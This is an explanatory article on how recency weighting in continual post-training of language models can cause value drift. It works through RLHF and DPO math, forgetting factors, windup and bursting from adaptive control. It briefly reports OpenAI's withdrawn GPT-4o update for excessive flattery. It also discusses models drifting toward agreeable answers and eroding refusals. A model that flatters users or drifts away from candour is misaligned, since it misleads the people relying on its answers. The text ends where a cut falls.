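# Recency weighting in continual post-training and the risk of value drift

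## How do deployed models keep learning from user feedback, and where does recency come in?

Continual post-training means repeatedly retraining a language model while people are using it. Each round starts from the current version and applies new feedback, which may be ratings, complaints, or behaviour such as keeping or deleting what the model wrote. If newer feedback influences the result more than older feedback, the training has recency weighting. Engineers may choose this weighting deliberately, or it may arise because they no longer train on older data.

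Users' preferences change, and a model fitted to old ones serves its present users worse. But recent feedback can also shift for other reasons. Suppose half of a chatbot's users have long preferred short answers, and this week the share is 60%. Tastes may have changed. But if only fifty people voted, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a ten-point swing could easily be noise. A product launch may also have brought in many new users on phones, or a few hundred accounts may have voted as a bloc. The training run receives the same 60% in every case. When does emphasising recent feedback help a model follow its users, and when does it let noise, a fad or an organised minority change its behaviour? The cumulative result, wanted or not, is value drift, a change over successive updates in the values that a model's behaviour expresses, such as how much candour it gives up to be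 agreeable.

### How feedback trains a model

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves, mostly through examples, ratings and other rewards. Nathan Lambert's online RLHF Book illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, gives the name, then continues with the governor of Florida and some stray headlines. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops. Lambert divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers), preference fine-tuning (learning which of several answers people like better) and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

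The standard mathematical description of a preference is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns each answer a to a prompt x a number r(x, a), the reward, and sets the probability that a person prefers a to b at

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula has no term for when a vote was cast. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a method built on it therefore treats any change of preference over time as label noise. If the voters of 2024 and those of 2026 disagree, the fitted reward falls between their preferences.

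A reward model is a network that engineers fit to many such comparisons, so that it can score answers nobody has compared. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a stand-in for what people want, and hard enough optimisation finds answers that score well and serve badly. RLHF therefore usually includes a brake:

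maximise the average of r(x, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, a fixed earlier version. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] over answers that π produces, so it measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, compares this penalty to an elastic band.

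The objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

π(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The odds between two answers thus shift by a factor of exp(reward gap/β). With β = 0.1 and a gap of 1, that factor is e^10, about 22,000. This sounds violent, but spread over an answer of 200 tokens (word pieces) it comes to about 5% per token.

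Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, runs the same formula backwards. If the reward determines the best model, then the model also determines a reward: β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison of two answers. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula removes the need for a separate reward model. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

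L = −log σ( β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)] ).

If training starts at the reference model, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the largest updates come from pairs the model ranks wrongly. Because every term is a ratio to π₀, the loss already includes the KL penalty, and the choice of reference model matters as much in DPO as in RLHF.

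### One update cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published the most explicit account of a fast cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains Composer, its coding agent. Each cycle starts with software in the editor recording how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens. Other products collect explicit votes, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Implicit signals, such as how users respond, are far more plentiful than votes but harder to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted them from two large collections of chat logs. Training on the content of users' feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

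The next step is to turn users' reactions into rewards. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) gives a simplified example from Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. An accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing no suggestion gets 0. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance then has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15, so the model should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's engineers choose these reward values, and so decide how readily the model makes suggestions.

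Training then adjusts the weights, and evaluation follows. Cursor runs each candidate against test suites to catch regressions and deploys it if the results are good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a slower process for ChatGPT, with offline tests, hands-on checks by experts, safety evaluations, and finally a trial on a small share of users. Once deployed, the new version writes the answers that users react to in the next round, so they can only judge the kinds of answers that previous updates have made the model likely to give.

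Published descriptions conflict on whether ordinary users' votes are used to train models. Krishnamurthy writes that the "Which answer do you prefer?" prompts serve only product testing and analytics, and that training labels come from paid annotators. That can't be true in general, since OpenAI reports using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery.

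The pace of updates varies by a factor of several hundred. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers released a new model every few months, whereas Tab needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step. Composer's cycle takes about five hours. Tab and Composer are both coding products from one company, so they show what is feasible but provide little evidence of what is typical. The GPT-4o updates may not be continual post-training in the strict sense, because OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model and doesn't specify how much each update inherits from the one before.

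### Four ways that recent feedback comes to count for more

The most visible way to favor recent feedback is to weight it explicitly. Son and colleagues multiply each comparison's term in the DPO loss by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the present time step, t is the step at which someone expressed the preference, and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the newest comparisons have weight 1, those twenty steps older have 0.36, and those a hundred steps older have 0.006. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. Control engineers have long used such a number, which they call a forgetting factor. Son and colleagues designed their method for a single dataset gathered over a long period, after which the model stays fixed, but they note that it adapts easily to training during deployment.

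Sequential training has a similar effect even without weights in the loss. Each round trains only on new data, so the model keeps what it learned earlier only to the extent that later updates leave it intact in the parameters. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a sequence of tasks lost an average of 13.93 points of accuracy on earlier tasks, a change measured as backward transfer. Replay, which mixes stored older data into each new round, reduced the drop to 2.29 points with a replay budget of just 1%, using the model's own confident answers to old prompts as the stored data. These experiments measured task skills, so it is an inference that a model's tone or values would fade at a comparable rate.

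*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey that treats continual alignment as a separate training stage, lists replay (which it calls rehearsal) among the main families of method. Replay can itself favour recent data, so how far back the stored data go deserves as much attention as whether a system uses replay. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on simulated users' reactions and replayed only the 150 most recent training examples. On the online-shopping tasks, one lesson usually supplied three or four examples, so the store held 40 to 50 lessons. At 30 tasks a day, if half of them yielded lessons, that would cover about three days.

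A third source of recency is the training method itself, which needs fresh feedback even when users' preferences stay the same. Reinforcement learning of the kind Cursor uses estimates how the average reward would change if the model's output probabilities shifted slightly. The simple form of that estimate is correct only for on-policy data, meaning feedback on outputs of the same model version that is being trained. After an update, the stored feedback applies to the previous version, and engineers must deploy the new one to collect valid data. Cursor's feedback therefore goes out of date within hours. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy and warn that older data would raise the risk of over-optimising a behaviour past the point where it helps.

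What the model learned from earlier data can persist, because the weights carry over from step to step. Still, each step reflects whoever was using the product in that window. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, so sampling error is probably small. But the mix of users can change with the time of day, since a European working morning is the middle of the night in California. This may skew successive updates, but that is an inference from the schedule, and neither of Cursor's posts reports a test of it.

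Finally, a developer can replace the reference model at each release, so that the KL penalty keeps the new model close to the previous version rather than to the original. Suppose users' feedback gives agreeable answers a reward advantage of 0.1 in every round, and β is 0.1. Under the exact solution above, with a fixed reference model, the odds in favour of the agreeable answer rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and stay there however many rounds follow. If the reference is updated to the latest release each time, the factors multiply, and after ten rounds the odds have risen about 22,000-fold. Old feedback is not discounted here, because every round's rewards add up. Recency comes in because the penalty measures distance from the latest release, so nothing pulls the model back to the original. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do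 not predict the size of the effect. Son and colleagues keep their reference model fixed over time. OpenAI and Cursor do not mention a reference model in their accounts of their updates, so it is a guess that any given product works this way.

### Recent feedback and immediate feedback

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". "Short-term" could mean that the feedback was recent, given last week rather than last year, or that it was immediate, given as soon as the user read the answer, before finding out how the advice turned out. Feedback can be immediate without being recent, such as a thumbs-up given two years ago, two seconds after the reply appeared. If a user followed the model's tax advice last spring and complains this morning after receiving a penalty notice, that feedback is recent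 but also informed by the outcome.

In its statement, OpenAI contrasts short-term feedback with how users' interactions develop over time, and promises to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". The problem it describes is therefore that the feedback captured users' immediate reactions. Weighting feedback differently by date would not have fixed this. If people tend to reward agreeable replies on first reading, as OpenAI says they sometimes do, then thumbs ratings from two years ago probably favor such replies, just as last week's do.

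Kongsilp's experiments separate the two properties. In one, simulated customers could see their conversation with a service agent but not the database in which the agent was supposed to carry out their request. The system trained overnight on the customers' reactions, so the feedback was very recent, and a separate model interpreted those reactions correctly. Even so, 80% of the lessons were failed attempts for which the customer had thanked the agent.

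In practice, fast update cycles tie learning from user feedback to recency. Composer's users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit, which fits inside a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished outcome rather than a single edit. But the demand for on-policy data, which comes from the current version of the model, discourages waiting for that feedback. If the consequences of an answer take three weeks to appear and a new version ships every five hours, about a hundred versions will have shipped by the time the user knows whether the answer was good.

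## What does a forgetting factor do, and how much forgetting is right?

In adaptive control, a branch of engineering, controllers keep re-estimating the system they control while it runs. An aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, and a radio channel changes as a phone moves, so measurements describe the present less accurately as they get older. Engineers therefore discount each measurement according to its age. The theory behind this discounting is exact for linear estimators, whose predictions are weighted sums of known inputs. A language model isn't a linear estimator, so using the theory to judge post-training is an inference, even where the arithmetic is exact.

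### Recursive least squares

The standard method is recursive least squares (RLS). Observation i consists of inputs φ_i and a result y_i, and the estimator predicts y_i as φ_i·θ, where θ stands for the unknown parameters. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, define the estimate at step k as the θ that minimises

the sum over i from 0 to k of λ^(k−i) · (y_i − φ_i·θ)²,

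plus a term for the initial guess, which fades at the same rate. Here λ is the forgetting factor, which discounts old squared errors just as Son and colleagues' γ discounts old comparisons. If λ = 1, all the errors count equally.

The estimator doesn't have to store the old data. With a single parameter, each observation updates two numbers:

1/P_new = λ/P_old + φ²

θ_new = θ_old + P_new · φ · (y − φ·θ_old).

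The term in brackets is the prediction error, and P sets how far a given error moves the estimate. Suppose θ is how strongly users prefer short answers, and each vote is a direct but noisy reading of it, so φ = 1. Then 1/P is a count of votes, with older votes discounted. With λ = 1, the hundredth vote moves the estimate by 1/100 of the prediction error, and the ten-thousandth by 1/10,000. If the preference jumps at that point, the estimate takes another 10,000 votes to get halfway to the new value. Goel and colleagues prove that P always shrinks to zero when λ = 1 and the data keep providing information about every parameter. Cui, Gaudio and Annaswamy (2021), in *New Algorithms for Discrete-Time Parameter Estimation*, count this among the main inadequacies of plain RLS.

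With λ below 1, the count stops growing when each new vote only replaces what the discount removes. That happens at N = λN + 1, or N = 1/(1−λ). For λ = 0.99 the count settles at 100, and every later vote moves the estimate by 1% of the prediction error, however many votes came before. RLS has then turned into a running average:

new estimate = λ · old estimate + (1−λ) · new vote.

After a jump, this average covers half the distance in 69 votes and 90% of it in 229.

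### How long is the memory?

The effective memory is 1/(1−λ), or 100 votes at λ = 0.99. The latest 100 votes then carry 63% of the total weight, and a vote that is 100 votes old weighs 0.37 times as much as the newest. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (Singh, 2026) also uses a second measure, (1+λ)/(1−λ), which is the number of equally weighted votes whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average. At λ = 0.99 it is 199.

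Three sources recommend forgetting factors ranging from 0.95 to 0.9999, which correspond to effective memories of 20 to 10,000 observations. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, gives 0.95 to 0.99 for slowly changing systems. MathWorks' *Recursive Algorithms for Online Parameter Estimation*, a guide to widely used engineering software, gives 0.98 to 0.995. Goel and colleagues give 0.99 to 0.9999, and add that engineers usually find suitable values by trial and error because performance is often extremely sensitive to the choice.

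These are counts of observations, so the same λ can correspond to a week or a quarter of an hour, depending on how quickly observations arrive. A product that collects a million votes a day collects 10,000 in about fourteen minutes.

### Lag against noise

The simplest case shows what the choice of λ trades away. Suppose the true preference θ takes a random step of variance q before each vote, and each vote adds independent noise of variance s. If the running average was off by e before the step, its new error is

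e_new = λ(e − step) + (1−λ) · noise.

The old error, the step and the noise are independent, so their variances add. Once the error variance V has settled, V = λ²(V + q) + (1−λ)²s, which gives

V = (λ²q + (1−λ)²s) / (1−λ²).

When 1−λ is small, V is approximately q/(2(1−λ)) + (1−λ)s/2. The first term is due to lag and grows as the memory gets longer, while the second is due to noise and shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at 1−λ = √(q/s).

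If s = 1 and q = 0.0001, a typical step is a hundredth the size of the typical noise in a vote. The best λ is then about 0.99, which gives a memory of about 100 votes and an error variance of about 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. If the steps and the noise are Gaussian, no method that uses only past votes can do better in the long run. *On cheap smoothing opportunities in identification of time varying systems* gives the general result that a Kalman filter set by the ratio q/s has the smallest possible mean squared error. With one parameter and one vote per step, that filter converges to this running average.

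| λ | Effective memory (votes) | Error variance, q = 0.0001 | Error variance, q = 0 | Weight of the latest 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 99.5% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.0125 | 0.010 | 63.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 39.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.0005 | 4.9% |

A memory length that is off by a factor of two raises error variance about 25% above its minimum, and one that is off by a factor of ten, in either direction, raises it to about five times the minimum.

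If preferences have stopped moving (q = 0), λ = 0.99 still leaves an error variance of about 0.005, however many votes arrive. *Convergence and Consistency of Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting* (Bruce, Goel and Bernstein, 2020) proves the general result for RLS that, with noisy data and a constant forgetting factor, the estimate converges on fixed parameters only if λ = 1. The paper also shows that the estimate can still converge if forgetting weakens over time, with λ = k/(k+1) at step k. But the newest vote's weight then falls roughly as 2/k, so this estimator also becomes slower and slower to react.

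With many parameters, one λ has to serve all of them. *Reconfigurable Structures for Direct Equalisation in Mobile Receivers* (2014) finds the same two terms for RLS in a phone receiver, with a noise cost proportional to the number of parameters. Suppose there are a hundred parameters and only one of them drifts, at q = 0.0001. The estimator now pays for noise a hundred times over and gains from forgetting only once, so the best common λ rises to about 0.999. The one parameter that moves then has a memory ten times too long, and its error variance is 0.05 instead of 0.01. (Discounting old data about parameters on which no new data arrive causes a different problem, windup.)

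The right amount of forgetting depends on the kind of change as well as its speed. If θ moves steadily by v per vote, the running average trails it by about v/(1−λ). Adding the square of that lag to the noise cost and minimising gives 1−λ = (4v²/s)^(1/3), the one-parameter form of a law that Singh derives. With s = 1 and v = 0.001, the preference moves 0.1 in a hundred votes, about as far as the random walk typically does. Yet the best memory is 63 votes, shorter than for the random walk, because a random walk often doubles back and reduces the lag, while a steady trend never does.

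### A fad of fifty votes

Suppose that fifty consecutive votes reflect a passing enthusiasm. At λ = 0.99 they carry 1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5% of the weight. If users had been evenly split on short answers and all fifty votes favoured them, the estimated share would rise from 50% to about 70%. At λ = 0.999 the same votes carry 4.9% of the weight, and the estimate reaches only 52%. But after a lasting change, the estimate would then take 693 votes to move halfway to the new value. After the fiftieth vote, the estimate is the same whether the change is a fad or lasting, because the running average has received the same votes in both cases.

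A longer memory also makes the distortion from a fad smaller but longer-lasting, without reducing its total. A vote's weight k votes later is (1−λ)λ^k, and these weights add up to 1 over all k for any λ below 1. A thousand votes after the fad ends, its votes still carry 1.8% of the weight at λ = 0.999, but almost none at λ = 0.99.

The rule 1−λ = √(q/s) doesn't account for fads, because it assumes that the noise in each vote is independent. Independent noise averages out as votes accumulate, but the votes in a fad all err in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't cancel the error. This matters most for busy products. If the fifty votes were one day's traffic, and traffic grew a hundredfold while preferences kept changing at the same daily rate, the change per vote would be a hundred times smaller, q = 0.000001, and the rule would give λ = 0.999. The memory would grow from 100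 votes to 1,000 but shrink from two days to about five hours. A one-day fad would then consist of 5,000 votes and carry 99.3% of the weight. The extra data would make the estimate better at averaging out independent noise but far more exposed to anything that sways a whole day's voters together.

### Estimating the speed of change

The best λ depends on q and s, which a developer has to estimate. The votes contain some information about both. One method is to group the votes into blocks of 1,000 and compare the averages of neighbouring blocks. With s = 1 and no drift, the differences have a variance of 0.002. A drift of q = 0.0001 adds about 0.067, so six blocks would usually be enough to detect it. But those 6,000 votes are sixty times the memory length they are used to choose, and the method assumes that preferences moved at the same speed throughout. It also counts past fads as drift,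 so a history full of fads gives a high estimate of q and therefore a short memory, which follows the next fad more closely.

Singh's method continuously estimates the speed of drift. It keeps two averages of squared prediction errors, with horizons of 30 and 20,000 steps. The slow average serves as the normal noise level, and Singh attributes any excess in the fast one to drift and shortens the memory accordingly. The slow average has to be very slow, because with a 30-step horizon it would rise with the fast one during drift and the difference would disappear. Singh also confines the memory to between about 20 and 2,000 observations, which limits the damage from a bad estimate.

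### Forgetting faster when predictions fail

Engineers call the broader idea variable-rate forgetting. The estimator forgets little or nothing while its prediction errors look like ordinary noise, and lowers λ when the errors are larger than noise would explain. Bruce and colleagues simulated a weight on a damped spring. At sample 100, the spring's stiffness rose tenfold and the damping fell to a hundredth of its earlier value. Their variable rule recovered the new parameters from noisy data in roughly 30 samples, while RLS with a constant λ of 0.99 had not recovered them by sample 200.

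Such a rule needs a threshold, and noise can cross it. In *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting Based on the F-Test*, Mohseni and Bernstein (2022) ran an earlier rule 1,000 times on almost the same system. At step 80, before anything had changed, 26% of the runs were forgetting needlessly. Their replacement compares the variance of roughly the last ten errors with that of the last eighty, and starts to forget only if the recent variance is larger by a statistically significant margin. With the significance level at 0.001, most runs still recovered from the change in fewer than 50 samples.

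The test guards against noise but not against fads. Suppose users give scores with a noise variance of 1, and a fad raises those scores by 3. With Mohseni and Bernstein's settings, the alarm would typically go off after about six votes, as it would for a lasting change of the same size. A stricter test would delay detection in both cases. If the estimator started with an effective memory of 100 votes and held λ at 0.9 throughout a fad lasting fifty votes, those fifty would end up with 95% of the weight, against 39.5% at a constant 0.99. When the fad ends, the errors grow again and the estimate can return quickly, but by then the estimator has discarded nearly everything it learned before the fad.

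With yes-or-no votes, this kind of rule can fail in the opposite way. If the estimated share is 50%, every vote differs from it by 50 percentage points. A run of identical votes then doesn't raise the average squared error, so neither a fad nor a real change triggers the rule. The rule would have to track the direction of the errors as well as their size.

Another approach is to use several forgetting factors at once instead of choosing one. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, ran fifteen estimators with forgetting factors from 0.95 to 0.9998, plus one that never forgets, and gave more weight to those whose past predictions had helped. They tested this on daily electricity demand in France from January 2019 to January 2021, using base forecasts from models trained only on data up to 2018. Although the method had no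 information about the dates of the COVID-19 lockdown, it reduced the root-mean-square error by 34.7% compared with combining the base forecasts alone.

A forecaster was right to adjust to the first lockdown, even though it lasted only eight weeks, because the aim was to predict the next day's demand. By the same criterion, a short memory would gain influence during a fad because it would predict the next votes better. Whether a developer should want that depends on whether the model is meant to match what users will upvote tomorrow or what they will still want next year. Errors in predicting the next vote only measure how well it matches what users will upvote tomorrow.

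## What are windup and persistent excitation?

A forgetting factor discounts all old data at the same rate, including data on questions that no new data addresses. When there are many parameters, new data may replace the lost information about some of them but not others. The estimator then becomes very sensitive to the next piece of evidence about the parameters whose information wasn't replaced, a fault that engineers call windup. Persistent excitation is the condition on the data that prevents this sensitivity from growing without limit. These results, too, are proved for linear estimators and controllers built on them, not for language models.

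### Information in each direction

With several parameters, φ and θ become lists of numbers and P becomes a square matrix. The RLS recursion keeps the form it had for one parameter:

P[k+1]^(−1) = λ · P[k]^(−1) + φ_k φ_k^T.

The information matrix, P^(−1), replaces the discounted count of votes. Each step multiplies the information in every direction by λ, but a new observation adds information only in the direction of its own inputs φ. P again sets the size of the next correction, which is P[k+1] · φ_k times the prediction error, so corrections are large in directions where information is low.

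A direction can be a combination of parameters. In one example from Goel and colleagues, the true parameters are 0.4 and 1.4, and every observation weights them equally. The data therefore determine their sum, 1.8, but not their difference. Starting from zero, RLS moves toward an estimate of 0.9 for each parameter. These estimates predict every observation correctly, although each is off by 0.5. A chatbot could have the same problem if its warm answers were always its long ones. Votes would then show that people liked the combination, but not whether they liked the warmth or the length.

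Goel and colleagues call a sequence of inputs persistently exciting if there are a window length N and positive numbers α and β such that, for every starting point j,

αI ≤ φ_j φ_j^T + … + φ_(j+N) φ_(j+N)^T ≤ βI.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequalities mean that any N+1 consecutive observations supply at least α and at most β of information in every direction. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (Lai and Bernstein, 2023) uses "persistent excitation" for the lower bound only and treats the upper bound as a separate condition that the inputs stay bounded. The lower bound matters more here, because it requires information to arrive regularly, and a large total is not enough. If votes on some question arrived at steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on, their number would grow forever, but the gaps between them would eventually become longer than any fixed window.

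Two results link this condition to the estimator's sensitivity. Goel and colleagues prove that if the data are persistently exciting and λ is below 1, P stays bounded, because the information in every direction eventually stays above

λ^N · (1−λ) · α / (1−λ^(N+1)).

The converse has also been proved. If P^(−1) stays between two positive bounds, the data must have been persistently exciting. So with a constant forgetting factor and bounded inputs, P stays bounded only if data arrive regularly in every direction.

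But the limit may be high. Suppose λ = 0.99 and a vote on some question arrives exactly once every 100 steps. The condition holds, yet the information about that question never exceeds 1/(1−0.99^100), or about 1.6 votes' worth, and each new vote moves the estimate 63% of the way toward that vote's value. Hovd and Bitmead warn more generally, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, that when excitation is persistent but poor, P can still grow large unless the forgetting factor is very close to 1.

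### Windup with two directions

Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, describe windup as a mismatch in which the algorithm discounts old information uniformly in all directions, but new data replace it only in the directions they excite. In the other directions, the corrections can become so large that the estimator responds mostly to noise.

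For example, a chatbot might have two directions, its tone (A) and how it answers a rare dangerous request (B). Before launch, the developer collects 100 votes' worth of information about each. After launch, every step brings one vote on A and none on B, and λ is 0.99. The information about A stays at 100, while the information about B shrinks by 1% a step and falls to 0.66 after 500 steps. If a vote on B then arrives, the information becomes 0.99 × 0.66 + 1 = 1.65, and the estimate moves 1/1.65, or 61%, of the way to that vote. At launch, it would have moved 1% of the way.

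| Steps without a vote on B | Information about B (votes) | Shift from one new vote, λ = 0.99 | Best shift if preferences drift at q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 37 | 3% | 2% |
| 200 | 13 | 7% | 3% |
| 300 | 4.9 | 17% | 4% |
| 500 | 0.66 | 61% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 10% |

The estimate for B doesn't change while no votes on B arrive. Goel and colleagues show that, in the one-parameter case, the estimate stays the same when the inputs are zero, while P grows geometrically. Suppose the estimate is a score from 0 to 1 for how firmly to refuse, and it stands at 0.95. At launch, a single vote for 0 would lower it to 0.94. After 500 steps without a vote on B, the same vote lowers it to 0.37. If the next vote on B is for 1, it raises the score only to 0.61.

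Windup occurs only when forgetting is combined with a lack of data. With λ = 1, B would keep its 100 votes' worth of information forever, and the new vote would count for 1%. With λ = 0.999, 500 steps without data on B would reduce the information only to 61 votes' worth, and the new vote would count for 1.6%. The loss depends on the length of the gap relative to the effective memory. A gap of five memory lengths cuts the information by a factor of about 150, whether the memory is 100 votes or 10,000.

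It is reasonable for the estimator to become somewhat more sensitive, since people's views on B may have changed while nobody was voting on it. The last column of the table shows how much more sensitive it should be, using the drift and noise of the earlier example (q = 0.0001, s = 1), for which λ = 0.99 is about the best choice. Each step without a vote on B adds 0.0001 to the uncertainty about B, which rises from 0.01 to 0.06 over 500 steps. The optimal Kalman filter would therefore give the new vote a weight of 0.06/(0.06 + 1), or about 6%. The forgetting factor gives it ten times as much, because it multiplies the uncertainty by 1/λ at each of those steps instead of adding a fixed amount. A value of λ that suits a direction with frequent votes can therefore make the estimator far too sensitive in a direction that has gone without votes for a long time.

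At this point, rounding errors alone can spoil the estimate. Goel and colleagues simulated an estimator with ten parameters, no measurement noise and λ = 0.999, using an input made of three sine waves. Each sine wave can supply information in two directions, so the three covered six directions and left four without data. P became so lopsided that rounding errors made the estimate diverge.

Control engineers also use the word "windup" for a different fault, integrator windup. Many controllers add up past errors and raise their output as the sum grows. Suppose a room stays an average of 5 degrees too cold for an hour with the heater at full power. The controller accumulates 300 degree-minutes of error. When the room reaches its target, the heater stays on until the sum falls again, which takes two and a half hours at 2 degrees too warm. Integrator windup comes from keeping too much of the past,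 so letting the sum decay would reduce it, whereas in an estimator decay causes windup.

### Why prediction errors give no warning

The obvious check on an estimator, comparing its predictions with incoming votes, would give almost no warning in the two-direction example. A vote on tone has inputs φ = (1, 0), so any error about B is multiplied by zero in the prediction. Errors on tone votes therefore look the same at step 500 as at step 1, even after the stray vote on B has cut the refusal score to 0.37. The only sign would be one large error in about 500 votes, which is easy to dismiss as an outlier.

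Goel and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the true parameters are fixed and there is no noise, the prediction error of RLS goes to zero even if the data are not persistently exciting, but the parameter estimates can remain wrong. In one of their simulations, the same estimator arrived at two different sets of incorrect parameters when given two different inputs, and the prediction errors vanished in both cases.

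Goel and colleagues suggest detecting the problem by monitoring the condition number of P, the ratio of its largest to its smallest value across directions. This ratio grows without limit when a direction receives no data and the estimator keeps forgetting. In the example, it rises from 1 at launch to 152 after 500 steps. The check adds little computation because RLS already computes P.

### Parameter drift

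Windup by itself leaves the estimate in place until new evidence arrives. Parameter drift is a slow movement of the estimate along directions that the data barely constrain. Hovd and Bitmead illustrate drift using a process with two unknown parameters, a and b, and a constant input. After an initial transient, the output depends only on the ratio b/(1+a). The true values are both 0.7, which gives a ratio of 0.41, but a = 1 and b = 0.82 fit the data just as well. In their simulation, the estimates quickly reached the line of pairs with the correct ratio, and then measurement noise moved them along it. The estimator used a simple gradient method with no forgetting factor and no P, so windup did not cause the drift, which requires only noise, poor excitation and corrections that never shrink to zero.

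In their second simulation, the estimator tuned a controller. The process had five unknown parameters, but the signal it had to follow consisted of two sine waves, enough to identify only four. The forgetting factor was 0.998, an effective memory of 500 samples, and Hovd and Bitmead capped P to limit windup. The estimates still drifted over about two million samples, although by less than 2%. Control was about as good as in another run where they stopped the drift, so the drift could not be detected from the controller's performance.

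### Bursting

Drift becomes dangerous when the estimator's output affects the data it will receive next. An adaptive controller bases its actions on its current estimates, and those actions determine the next measurements. A controller that works well holds the process steady, so the measurements carry little information. The estimates can then drift to values that make the controller unstable. Small deviations grow until the output swings violently. These swings carry enough information to correct the estimates, so the process settles down and the drift begins again. Control engineers call each such episode a burst.

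In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, Anderson (1985) found this behaviour in several widely known algorithms and recommended inputs that contain many frequencies to prevent it. In *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, España and Praly (1993) credit that paper as the first to show that disturbances can cause abrupt, explosive transients even when all the signals stay bounded. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, still listed bursting among the failures that engineers had to explain and learn to avoid before they could trust adaptive control.

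A small example from Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, shows how a controller can perform perfectly with a wrong estimate. At each step the process follows

next output = 1.5 · output + 0.9 + control.

The controller's model omits the constant 0.9 and has one unknown, the multiplier θ, whose true value is 1.5. To hold the output at 1, the controller applies control = 1 − θ · output, using its current estimate of θ. The estimate settles at 2.4, and the output is then 1.5 − 2.4 + 0.9 + 1 = 1. While the output stays at 1, a multiplier of 2.4 produces the same measurements as a multiplier of 1.5 plus a constant of 0.9.

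The wrong estimate affects how the system responds to a disturbance. If the estimate stays at 2.4, each deviation from the target is multiplied by 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9 at the next step, so it changes sign and slowly dies out. If the omitted constant were 1.1, the estimate would approach 2.6, where the multiplier is −1.1 and deviations grow with every step. Åström's simulations of the unstable case show repeated bursts.

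In this example, the constant output of 1 persistently excites the model's one parameter, so persistent excitation isn't enough protection on its own. España and Praly analyse the same kind of process and find that the outcome depends on how strong the reference signal (the target the output should follow) is relative to the disturbance. When the disturbance is small and the reference is larger than it, the estimates settle, and España and Praly expect no bursts. With a weaker reference, bursts can occur even though the reference is persistently exciting. The drift speed is roughly proportional to the square of the disturbance, so halving both the reference and the disturbance makes the quiet period about four times as long but doesn't remove the instability at the end of it.

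Learning more slowly doesn't reliably prevent drift either. In *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) prove that estimates can move steadily away from the right values even when the signals are persistently exciting and the adaptation rate is arbitrarily small. This happens when too much of the signal's energy lies at frequencies where unmodeled parts of the process turn corrections in the wrong direction. In that case, a lower rate only slows the drift.

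### Would a better algorithm help?

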